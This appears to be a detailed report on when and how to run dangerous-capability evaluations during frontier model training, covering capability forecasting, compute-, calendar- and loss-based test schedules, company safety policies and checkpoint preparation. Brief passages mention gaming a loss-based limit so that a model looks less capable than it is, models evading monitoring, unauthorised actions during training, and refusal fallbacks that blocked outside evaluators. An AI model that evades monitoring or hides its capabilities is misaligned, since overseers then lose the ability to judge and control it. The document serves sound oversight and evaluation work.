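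A tolerance of 0.1 in loss can allow a large error in model size. In a separate forecast for a hard programming benchmark, Snell and colleagues estimated that Llama 2 models would begin to improve at a loss 0.15 below that of the largest, which has 70 billion parameters. They estimated that reaching this loss would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no such model to test the forecast. At that rate, an error of 0.1 in loss corresponds to nearly a threefold error in model size. However, many of the errors on the four main tasks were much smaller than 0.1.

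The method also predicts only when accuracy will rise above its floor, not how fast it will rise afterwards, so it can't predict when accuracy will cross a 10% threshold. It requires a training set for the task, often including subsets of a few hundred examples. For a dangerous ability, the developer would be writing examples that teach the ability and making copies of the model that are better at it. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well where an agent has to combine many skills, as it would in most realistic attacks.

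### Trends across public models

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected ordinary benchmark scores for 77 public base models instead of training their own. They looked for the combinations of scores that varied most from model to model and found that three accounted for about 97% of the variation. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict a model's score on a harder task from these three numbers.

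In their main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. They also published their curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, the largest with 405 billion parameters. Several abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent followed the predicted curves. In a separate test, Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks from weaker models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) supports the general approach, which had an average squared error of 1.47 on held-out tasks, compared with 3.56 for a law based on model size alone. A more structured estimate of capabilities reduced the error to 1.16.

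But Ruan and colleagues' curve predicts a larger model's score on a hard task from that model's own scores on easier benchmarks at the same point in training. A developer that wants a forecast for day 50 must therefore first forecast the easier benchmark scores for day 50. The method also depends on other models having made some progress on the task, which may not be true when a frontier model is the first to gain an ability.

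Predicting an ability from ordinary scores may be more useful as a check on elicitation. If a checkpoint's scores imply a 5% success rate on a task and testers measure zero, they have reason to suspect that the test is failing to elicit the ability. They should compare the checkpoint with models that have had similar post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can shift scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute.

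### Rare behaviour in heavy use

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked how likely it is that one of the next hundred thousand queries will produce harmful output if the first few hundred produce none. For each query, they estimated the probability p that the model's response shows the behaviour. They then took −log(−log p), which is the PassUntil scale with its sign reversed, and fitted a straight line between the ten highest values and the logarithm of how rare each one was. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually high or low values, justifies this fit.

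Suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1%. By the same arithmetic as the day-25 forecast above, the line gives a p of at least 4.6% for one query in 10,000 and at least 13% for one in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues forecast a model's behavior on up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. When they predicted the risk from the worst query among requests for instructions for making dangerous substances, 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and about a third of all the forecasts were too low. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated the risk 72% of the time. They tested only new queries from the same source, so the results provide little evidence about an attacker who adapts to the model's answers.

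Later papers build on this work. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) took 309 queries in 25 wordings each and used 30% of them to model the risk from the rest. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model itself so that its worst risks become easier to forecast. The main limitation of Jones and colleagues' method for interim evaluation is that it forecasts the effects of heavier use of one checkpoint, not the effects of more training, so a developer would have to repeat it at every evaluation.

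### Forecasts after reinforcement learning

Much of this work used base models, and reinforcement learning can change the trend. More recent experiments have tested whether the effects of reinforcement learning are predictable too.

Once reinforcement learning is under way, its progress often follows an S-shaped curve. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) modelled the pass rate after compute C as R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B), where R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B is the steepness. They fitted this curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run and closely predicted the next 50,000. For a larger model, they used the first 16,000 hours to predict progress up to 45,000 hours, or 2.8 times the compute used for the fit.

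The conditions were favourable because the training method was stable and the test used maths problems from the same collection as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues also left out roughly the first 1,500 hours of each run because including them made the fit less stable. If a dangerous ability is still close to zero, the developer may have only such early data.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested similar curves on tasks outside the training data. A model trained on mathematics kept improving roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute, but one trained on both mathematics and code levelled off. A forecast that assumed steady improvement therefore overestimated the second model's performance by a growing margin. Scores on individual benchmarks were also less stable than their average, which matters because a developer usually needs to forecast one specific ability.

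If a checkpoint that has not yet had reinforcement learning occasionally succeeds at a task over many attempts, the model may do that task reliably after post-training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that the more problems a pretraining checkpoint could solve at least once in k attempts, the better it generally did after reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) recommends the same measure, with a large k, for choosing which fine-tuned model to train further. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that on factual questions, the gap between models before and after reinforcement learning narrowed as the number of attempts increased to 256.

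Pretraining loss also helps predict later abilities. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models under 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and found that pretraining loss predicted how well a model solved puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning. A one-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern in mathematics. But the team couldn't estimate the eventual performance ceiling from short runs, and on hard puzzles, reinforcement learning brought out correct moves that had been almost absent before it.

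Reinforcement learning can also raise a model's performance above what its base model achieves under repeated sampling. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model with a trillion parameters and measured the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. That share rose early in training and then levelled off, while first-attempt accuracy kept rising.

### Breaks in the curve

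The main objection to all these forecasts is that a curve fitted to results below a threshold cannot show a break above it. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) demonstrated this for four-digit addition, using a type of curve designed to have bends. Even in a simulation with no noise, the fit predicted performance beyond the bend only when it included results from training sets of at least 415 examples, very close to the bend. More results from smaller training sets would not have helped.

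In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model was trained with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that it had never solved in repeated sampling. After a warm-up phase that gave partial credit, it solved fewer than 1% of them for about 450 training steps, then quickly improved until it solved nearly all of them. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that when some training tasks are much harder than others, performance can plateau for a long time and then rise rapidly.

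A developer can also create a break by changing the training data. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a model a search problem that it failed to solve, even with several improved training methods. When they added easier versions of the problem to the training data, the model eventually solved the hard one. A forecast of no progress would have been right until the data changed, so a developer should discard its earlier forecasts after such a change.

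Researchers have made some progress in predicting abilities that show no visible early signs. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) made such a prediction for a small artificial task, but each data point was an average of more than 100 training runs, and a developer has only one run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that chance affects when an ability appears during training, just as Zhao and colleagues had found that it affects the model size at which an ability appears.

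Signals from inside the network can give warning in a single run. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studied 30 small language models that differed only in their random seeds. In each, a component that tracks the previous token formed before the model learned to continue repeated patterns, and its timing predicted the later ability about 15% of the training run in advance. However, when the researchers prevented models from learning the ability, this signal alone raised a false alarm in all ten runs. Combining it with signals from other parts of the mechanism removed the false alarms. As with Nanda and colleagues' network, the researchers had to know the mechanism beforehand, and nobody has a comparable account of how a large model plans a cyberattack.

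A forecast can be wrong and still justify an earlier look. On day 25 of the example run, the developer forecasts that the model will reach the 2% alert threshold on about day 33 and the 10% capability threshold on about day 82. The next look is scheduled for day 50, so the developer adds one on day 33. If the true success rate moves in a straight line on the forecasting scale between looks, it is about 2.7% by day 33, and testers would expect about eight successes in 300 attempts. If they measured the rate accurately, they would then forecast that the model will reach 10% on about day 56, close to the true date, day 53.

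A developer can use forecasts to add evaluations to its schedule but shouldn't use them to remove any. If it tests early because of a mistaken forecast, it runs an unnecessary test, but if it delays a test, the model may cross the capability threshold undetected. A sudden jump in ability with no earlier signal would not trigger an extra evaluation, so only those already scheduled could catch it.

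### How much error a safety margin can absorb

Setting a safety margin is more demanding, because the developer relies on the forecast to decide whether training can safely continue. Suppose compute grows by a factor g between evaluations, and the true crossing can occur at as little as 1/e of the forecast compute. The developer can train until the next evaluation only if the forecast crossing is at least g × e times the compute used so far, so g × e is the minimum safety margin.

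A method with a reach of R cannot support a margin greater than R, so it is useless for setting the margin once e exceeds R/g. In the example run, compute doubles between looks, so the limit on e is R/2.

| Method and task | Reach in compute | Largest error it can absorb |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, repeated sampling | 2.6 | 1.3 times |
| Snell and colleagues, exam questions | 4.3 | 2.2 times |
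| Snell and colleagues, school mathematics | 3.9 | 2.0 times |
| Snell and colleagues, grammar | 2.3 | 1.2 times |
| Snell and colleagues, commonsense | 1.9 | none |
| Khatri and colleagues, smaller model | 2.0 | none |
| Khatri and colleagues, larger model | 2.8 | 1.4 times |

Snell et al. shortened their data until the predictions failed, so their figures are close to the real limits for those tasks. Hu et al. and Khatri et al. may have been able to predict further ahead than they tried to. All of the figures come from harmless tasks, and a developer cannot be sure of predicting as far ahead on a dangerous one.

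The day-25 forecast in the example run put the crossing at day 82 instead of day 53, an error of a factor of about 1.5. If the developer tested each time compute doubled, the margin would have to be about 3.1 times current compute to allow for an error that large, which is further ahead than Hu and colleagues showed they could predict. Testing after every 25% increase in compute would reduce the required margin to 1.9 times.

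A margin in test score has a similar limit. The example run's alert threshold of 2% and capability threshold of 10% differ by a factor of five, so a forecast that could be five times too low cannot distinguish a model at one threshold from a model at the other. More than a quarter of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were off by more than a factor of ten, though not all of those were too low.

A developer can estimate its forecasting error by comparing earlier forecasts with later results. In the example run, the forecasts were 0.56% for day 25 and 4.6% for day 50, but the true rates were 1% and 8%. Both forecasts were too low, which suggests that the ability is accelerating and that the next forecast will also be too low. But if the model has never succeeded at the task, the developer has no past forecasts of the model's success rate to check and no basis for choosing e.

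## When to test: compute, calendar time and training loss

A developer with no usable forecast of a dangerous ability still has to decide when to test for it. To schedule tests, it needs a quantity that it can measure throughout the run and that changes as the model improves. Companies have mostly used training compute and calendar time, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a role for pretraining loss. Many policies also call for tests at certain events, such as the end of a training stage, regardless of these measures.

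### Compute

Developers know exactly how much compute they have used, and a model's loss tends to fall by a similar proportion each time compute doubles. Policies usually count effective compute, which also reflects better algorithms and data. If a developer uses three times as much compute and its new methods get three times as much out of each unit, effective compute grows ninefold.

Anthropic published the first such rule in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk. The company promised to run dangerous-capability evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and every three months. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, set the multiple at two. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, aimed for six, with a further test for every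 three months of fine-tuning. The three companies had similar models and similar worries, but their multiples ranged from two to six, which suggests that they relied more on judgement than on measurements of how fast a dangerous ability grows.

Any of these multiples leaves a long gap at the end of a run. If each evaluation comes at g times the compute of the one before, the last interval contains 1 − 1/g of the run's compute. The table applies this to the example run, counting back from an evaluation on day 100.

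| Compute multiple between looks | Looks from day 6 onwards | Last look before the end | Share of compute between the final two looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 13 | day 80 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 7 | day 67 | 33% |
| 2 | 5 | day 50 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | day 25 | 75% |
| 6 | 2 | day 17 | 83% |

The true success rate in the example run passes the 2% alert threshold on about day 30 and the 10% capability threshold on about day 53. A developer that tests at each doubling sees a rate of 8% on day 50, three days before the rate passes the capability threshold. With fourfold spacing, it sees 1% on day 25 and 40% on day 100, after training for 47 days above the capability threshold. With tests at every 25% increase, it gets three results between the two thresholds, on days 33, 41 and 51.

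The developer could also space the same five evaluations evenly, on days 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. On day 40, the true rate is about 4.7%, and the developer would have 13 days' warning instead of three. However, an ability that emerged on day 7 would go undetected until day 20. That is often a reasonable trade, because early in a run the new model mostly gains abilities that the developer's previous models already had. If the new model will end with four times the compute of its predecessor and the training method is the same, it reaches the predecessor's level on about day 25, so most of the evaluations should come after that.

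From October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) required a comprehensive assessment only when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had such an assessment. According to the definition METR quotes, this meant at least four times the effective compute, as judged by automated tests in risky domains, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation methods. A designated officer could order an assessment at other times. Otherwise, a run that ended within six months at 3.9 times the effective compute of the last assessed model required no comprehensive assessment, during training or after it.

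### The sixfold buffer

The 2023 policy also required a model that passed its evaluation to be at least a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level, so that it would still be below that level at the next test, after a fourfold increase. This margin leaves room for a forecast that is wrong by a factor of 1.5 (six divided by four). The day-25 forecast in the example run was wrong by slightly more than that.

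In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that it had not established this buffer. Its evaluations in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the buffer. Its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions", and it had relied on observations and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

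This was a sensible admission, and the later literature suggests that few others could have done better. Snell and colleagues' method, for instance, reached at most 4.3, short of six. Anthropic's reason for not worrying is less convincing. A buffer matters most when an ability does not improve smoothly, so smooth progress in the past is poor evidence that a developer can go without one.

According to the same review, the most recent round of evaluations finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic said the extra time had let its teams improve elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Doubling the interval was a much bigger change than a three-day delay called for, but the reason was serious, since a hurried test can miss an ability altogether. Some of the evaluations had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the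 model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. A developer may learn more by testing half as often with good elicitation than by testing often with poor elicitation.

By December 2025, most companies had stopped tying evaluations to a numerical increase. Of the policies METR quotes, only those of Anthropic and Naver, a South Korean internet company, still did. Naver aims to assess its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold, using compute as a rough indicator of performance. OpenAI's policy at the time applied to any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold. It provided for testing a checkpoint during development if the company's forecasts and threat models indicated a severe risk before release. Google DeepMind promised assessments at "various moments", and Amazon promised them "on an ongoing basis", including during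 training.

Vaguer wording lets a company adapt its schedule to what it finds, but outsiders can no longer tell when a test is overdue. Anthropic's three-day slip was visible only because the policy contained a number. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. They also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. They point out that unless companies record changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has sensibly revised a commitment or backed away from it.

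### Calendar time

A test schedule based on training compute ends when training does, but a model's usable abilities can keep growing as people find better prompts, tools and fine-tuning methods. Anthropic measured this progress in months because, as its policy explained, it had no metric that could estimate the effect more precisely. Microsoft's policy, as METR quotes it, also calls for a preliminary assessment at least every six months to account for better fine-tuning and tools, in addition to assessments during and after pretraining.

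In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to rely more on calendar time. Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which periodically assess the overall risk from the company's models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force from July, says the reports will cover the models' capabilities, how they might cause harm, and the safeguards in place, and will explain whether the benefits of training or deploying the models justify the risks. Anthropic aims to have independent outsiders review the reports. It can also update its assessment of an individual model between reports.

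A report like this covers more than a test score does, because risk also depends on a model's safeguards and how people use it. With strong safeguards, a model with a dangerous ability may pose little risk, and less than a weaker model that thousands of employees use with few restrictions. Reporting on a regular schedule also lets staff and outside reviewers plan their work, and the developer can tell whether a test is due without converting its latest algorithmic improvements into effective compute.

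The drawback is that report dates need not match any particular point in a training run. If the reports came six months apart, the whole 100-day example run could fit between two of them. Anthropic also describes the reports as quantifying risk across its deployed models, and a half-trained checkpoint is not deployed. A developer that relied on periodic reports alone could therefore have a dangerous checkpoint on its servers before any report covered it.

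A fixed calendar interval also covers more progress when progress speeds up. Anthropic's policy gives illustrative figures in its definition of what it would mean for the pace of AI development to double. Effective compute grows ninefold in a year at the baseline pace and 81-fold at double that pace.

| Growth in effective compute | Growth in six months | Time for a fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|
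| 9-fold a year | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| 81-fold a year | 9-fold | 3.8 months |

A developer that tests every six months or after each fourfold increase in compute, whichever comes first, doesn't need to know how fast progress will be. At the slower pace, the six-month limit comes first. Compute reaches the fourfold limit first at the faster pace, where a developer using only the calendar would let it grow ninefold between tests.

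### Pretraining loss

Loss measures what training has achieved, regardless of the mix of hardware, data and algorithms used. The developer calculates it on text that the model has not trained on by averaging −log p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training software already tracks loss, so checking it takes almost no extra work. Du and colleagues' experiments also give some reason to think that loss tracks ability, since their models of three sizes began to improve on the same tests at about the same loss.

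Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that loss should become a shared measure of progress among AI developers. He holds that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly harness what this process produces. He published OpenAI's own figures, although they help competitors see how far the company has got. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists log-perplexity on the company's main evaluation data as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

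Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be, and he warns that developers may not be testing for them. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models past that limit by the time anyone first uses one.

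METR soon pointed out how soon that deadline might arrive. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for models released since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and under five months at the later one.

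Part of this acceleration may be a one-off recovery. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the research accumulated in that time all at once, starting with a model that appeared around March 2026. If so, the steep line will not last. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurements, and notes that OpenAI admitted its held-out dataset was small. The blog's author doubts that this explains the acceleration.

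METR has also hypothesized that models differ in how well they use several output tokens. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), this might explain why OpenAI's loss figures break from their earlier trend while two broad indices of ability do not. Whatever its cause, the discrepancy is a problem for scheduling tests by loss. If loss can fall seven times as fast without a matching break in measured ability, a drop of 0.02 does not represent a fixed amount of new ability, and a developer can't choose one step size and keep it for years.

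### What loss leaves out

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in return and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, where models now gain much of their ability.

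A Japanese summary of the reply, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives loss figures for four OpenAI models beside their scores on a general capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A developer that tested GPT-4o and then ran a new test whenever loss fell by another 0.02 would have tested GPT-4.5, which scored ten points higher on the index, but skipped o3, which scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Anthropic saw smaller gains at nearly equal loss in its own models: Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140.

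Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a loss measure misses. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a line that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its base model's loss. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (52%, 95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) happened without any change in loss. He isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' closed models, or that it would hold if a limit on loss pushed developers to put more effort into other methods.

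Kaplan also raises that last possibility as an objection. As oaoage summarises him, a limit on loss alone would shift development towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make a model stronger. The objection applies much less to a developer that uses loss only to decide when to test, because that developer has no reason to change how it trains. It would still need another way to schedule tests after pretraining.

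Within a single pretraining run, testing at set levels of loss gives nearly the same schedule as testing at set levels of compute, because loss is a predictable function of compute if the method and data stay the same. For instance, if each doubling of compute cuts loss by 5%, a run with a loss of 1.00 on day 6 reaches 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 at the next four doublings. Tests at equal steps in loss would then fall close to the doublings, again with about half of the compute between the final two. Loss is more informative when a developer has changed its algorithms or data since the last run, because it shows directly how far ahead the new model is. A loss well below forecast is also a good reason for an extra test.

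### Tokenizers and gaming

A developer can compare loss figures only if it calculates them the same way. The main complication is the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. For example, two models might predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second figure falls inside Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70, and the first is close to GPT-4's loss.

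According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a common limit on loss per token would make Anthropic look much closer to the limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard. One way is to divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, and Ivanov's analysis used a measure that does not depend on the tokenizer. OpenAI and Anthropic also each measured loss on their own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not the levels, as oaoage notes. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset.

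Gaming is harder to fix. Under a common limit, a developer gains if its model's loss makes the model look less capable than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives probability zero to any text containing that letter, so its loss is infinite, though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this, but subtler versions might involve an odd tokenizer or training data that raises loss in ways that are hard to undo. A company might also switch to a different training objective, such as predicting several tokens at once, for ordinary technical reasons, and it may be unclear whether it has gamed the measure. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to see whether its loss falls suspiciously easily.

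They still support the proposal because any concrete number is harder to dispute than a company's own argument that its model is safe. Davidmanheim agrees that loss is probably harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, but he considers any limit that covers only pretraining insufficient. A developer that distorts the loss in its own private schedule misleads only itself, but outsiders who use the loss to decide when to demand a test have to check how the developer produced it.

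According to oaoage, Anthropic's alternative is to track several indicators together: general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This is probably the better approach for scheduling. However, each indicator needs its own evaluation, whereas software computes loss continuously, which is the main attraction of using loss.

### Events

Some changes can raise a model's ability sharply while compute, calendar time and training loss barely change. The clearest case is the start of a reinforcement-learning stage. A jump like the one in *RL Grokking Recipe* can begin and end within a single stage, so a developer who waits for total compute to increase fourfold before testing again could easily miss it. It is safer to test at the start of the stage, to get a baseline, and to schedule later tests by training steps within the stage. A change in the training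 tasks calls for the same testing, since it can make a hard task learnable.

New tools can move a checkpoint past both thresholds of the example run without any further training, because a modest gain in reliability per step, like the one from 0.8 to 0.9 on the 20-step task, can be enough. A test is therefore out of date once the tools change, and a developer should repeat it with the new tools before staff start using them with the model.

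Existing policies contain various triggers of this kind. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, covers agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance what the company's systems can do, major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as permission to fine-tune it, and minor updates that prove unexpectedly capable. Google DeepMind may run evaluations when a stage of pretraining or post-training finishes. Magic, which develops coding models, uses a test score as a trigger. Once a model exceeds 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public programming test, at the end of a run, the company must put a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations in place before substantial further development. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows developers to define trigger points by time, compute, stage of development, or what a model has access to.

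A trigger such as Magic's is easy to check, but it relies on a link between ordinary programming and the dangerous ability. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, relies on a similar link when it compares its model with another company's model that is definitely below a capability threshold. If G42's model scores lower on relevant public tests, G42 presumes that it is below the threshold too. This comparison saves work for a company well behind the frontier, but it is weaker evidence about a specialised model, which may have an unremarkable score on a broad test and still be far ahead in one dangerous skill.

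Other triggers are more open to interpretation. The person who decides whether an increase is "significant", "substantial" or "material" usually works for the company that would bear the delay. Stelling and colleagues found similar discretion throughout the policies they studied, often at the points where a company would have to take costly action. A developer can reduce this discretion by specifying in advance which results would trigger an extra evaluation. In the example run, it might add one whenever a measured success rate is more than twice the forecast, a general benchmark score exceeds its forecast by a set number of points, or the model takes an unauthorised action during training.

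Event triggers can't replace regularly scheduled evaluations, because a developer will list only the events it has thought of. Their main use is to bring the next scheduled evaluation forward.

### Testing more often near a threshold

A fixed multiple gives the same spacing between evaluations for a harmless model and a nearly dangerous one. The rule for safety margins can be used to adjust that spacing. If forecasts can place the threshold crossing too late by a factor of e, the next evaluation must come no later than the forecast crossing divided by e. As the model gets closer to the threshold, this limit gets closer to the current point in training.

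Suppose the developer in the example run allows for an error of 1.5. On day 25, it forecasts a crossing on day 82, so the rule permits it to wait until day 55. That would be two days too late, but the separate forecast for the alert threshold has already prompted a test on day 33. That test gives an accurate result, and the developer now forecasts a crossing on day 56 and has to test again by day 37. On day 37, the forecast and the limit are unchanged, so the permitted wait has shrunk from 30 days to four and then to zero. Testing more often can no longer help. The developer can continue training only if it accepts a risk that the model will cross before the next result, or first introduces the safeguards that the capability threshold calls for.

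If the developer had allowed for an error of 2, the limit would have been day 41 at the first forecast and day 28 at the second, which is before the day-33 look itself. With a cautious allowance, the schedule therefore runs out well before the crossing. Sampling error makes this worse, because the day-33 forecast is based on about eight successes in 300 attempts.

If an ability appears abruptly, the developer will have had no earlier sign of it and so no reason to test more often. The regular interval between tests therefore has to be short enough to be acceptable even when every result is zero, which is an argument against letting compute grow four- or sixfold between tests late in a run.

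### What a look costs

Testing more often takes computing power and, above all, people's time. An automated set of questions may need little human attention once it exists. The simulated attacks with novices that the Frontier Model Forum describes need far more. Participants learn from taking part, so a developer would have to recruit new people for each round of testing. Running thirteen such studies in 100 days would be impractical. Each additional round also adds another chance of a false alarm.

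Several policies deal with this by splitting testing into two stages. Microsoft runs a quick assessment of leading indicators and reserves deeper testing for models that show frontier capabilities. Meta tests a first checkpoint and studies a threat in detail only if the model performs well enough on the relevant skills. Anthropic's earlier policy also began with a preliminary assessment. A developer using this approach might run automated tests at every 25% increase in compute and keep its expensive studies for two or three points in training, plus any checkpoint that the automated tests flag.

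The quick test then has to err on the side of raising the alarm, because if it misses an ability, the full test never takes place. A false alarm leads to only one unnecessary full test. For a task with many steps, the quick test should record partial progress. Evaluators should also occasionally run the full test when the quick test has found nothing, to check whether it missed an ability.

The developer also has to count the time that a test takes. Suppose a full test takes ten days and training continues in the meantime. The result for the day-50 checkpoint then arrives on day 60, a week after the model has crossed the capability threshold, and by then its true success rate is about 14%. The delay eliminates the three days' warning that testing at each doubling of compute would otherwise give. Until the new result arrives, the developer is relying on the result for the day-25 checkpoint,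 so training compute has grown by a factor of 2.4 since the last checkpoint with a known result, rather than by a factor of two. To allow for a forecasting error of a factor of 1.5 as well, the developer needs a margin of 3.6 times current compute instead of three.

With tests at every 25% increase, the result for the day-33 checkpoint would arrive on day 43, ten days before the crossing. If the developer could finish a full test in two days, even the day-50 result would arrive just in time, provided that the faster test elicited the ability equally well. Anthropic's 2024 review illustrates how difficult that is, since its teams used their three extra days to improve elicitation. The remaining option is to pause the run at the checkpoint until the result arrives. Training would then not advance during the test, but very expensive machines would sit idle unless the developer had other work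 for them.

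## Testing one checkpoint: preparation and number of attempts

On day 50 of the example run, the training software saves a checkpoint with a true success rate of 8% on the dangerous task. In its raw form, the checkpoint might fail nearly every attempt. Before anyone can act on a score, testers must turn it into a usable model, decide whether it warrants expensive expert studies, and choose how many attempts to give it.

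### Preparing the checkpoint

A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining has learned only to continue text. If a tester asks it to find a flaw in a program, it may write a second request or an imaginary forum discussion, and the scoring software will record a failure. Testers therefore copy the checkpoint and give the copy a short version of the post-training the finished model will receive, such as fine-tuning on conversations and examples of tool use. Developers usually reduce the size of weight updates towards the end of pretraining, which lowers loss, so testers can train the copy briefly with shrinking updates too. The main run continues from the original weights.

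The improvement from post-training is part of the risk, though some developers may object that including it means testing a better model than the one they have. The developer intends to do the same post-training, and a thief who stole the weights could do it too.

For tasks that involve many actions, the copy also needs a harness, which is software that lets a model run commands, read the results and try again. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the company tested its model alone and as several cooperating agents, with internal tools in both cases. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a review of what developers disclose, lists the harness, the tools and the use of extended thinking among the details of one company's test set-up. Without such details, a reader can't tell whether a low score is due to the model or the set-up.

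Each attempt also needs a large enough token budget. The UK AI Security Institute's *Optimal stopping* warns that tests with a fixed budget can systematically underestimate agents, especially newer ones, and that some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. Testers may therefore have to choose between more attempts and longer ones. Suppose the total budget covers either 300 short attempts with a 0.5% success rate or 30 attempts ten times as long with a 10% success rate. The expected number of successes is 1.5 for the short attempts and three for the long ones. For a fixed total budget, longer attempts produce more expected successes whenever the success rate grows by a larger factor than the length of each attempt.

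Refusals are another obstacle. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate that model because of Anthropic's protective policies. Testers could not readily tell whether the full model or a lesser one had answered, and on the ProgramBench benchmark, the rate of fallback to the lesser model was 100%.

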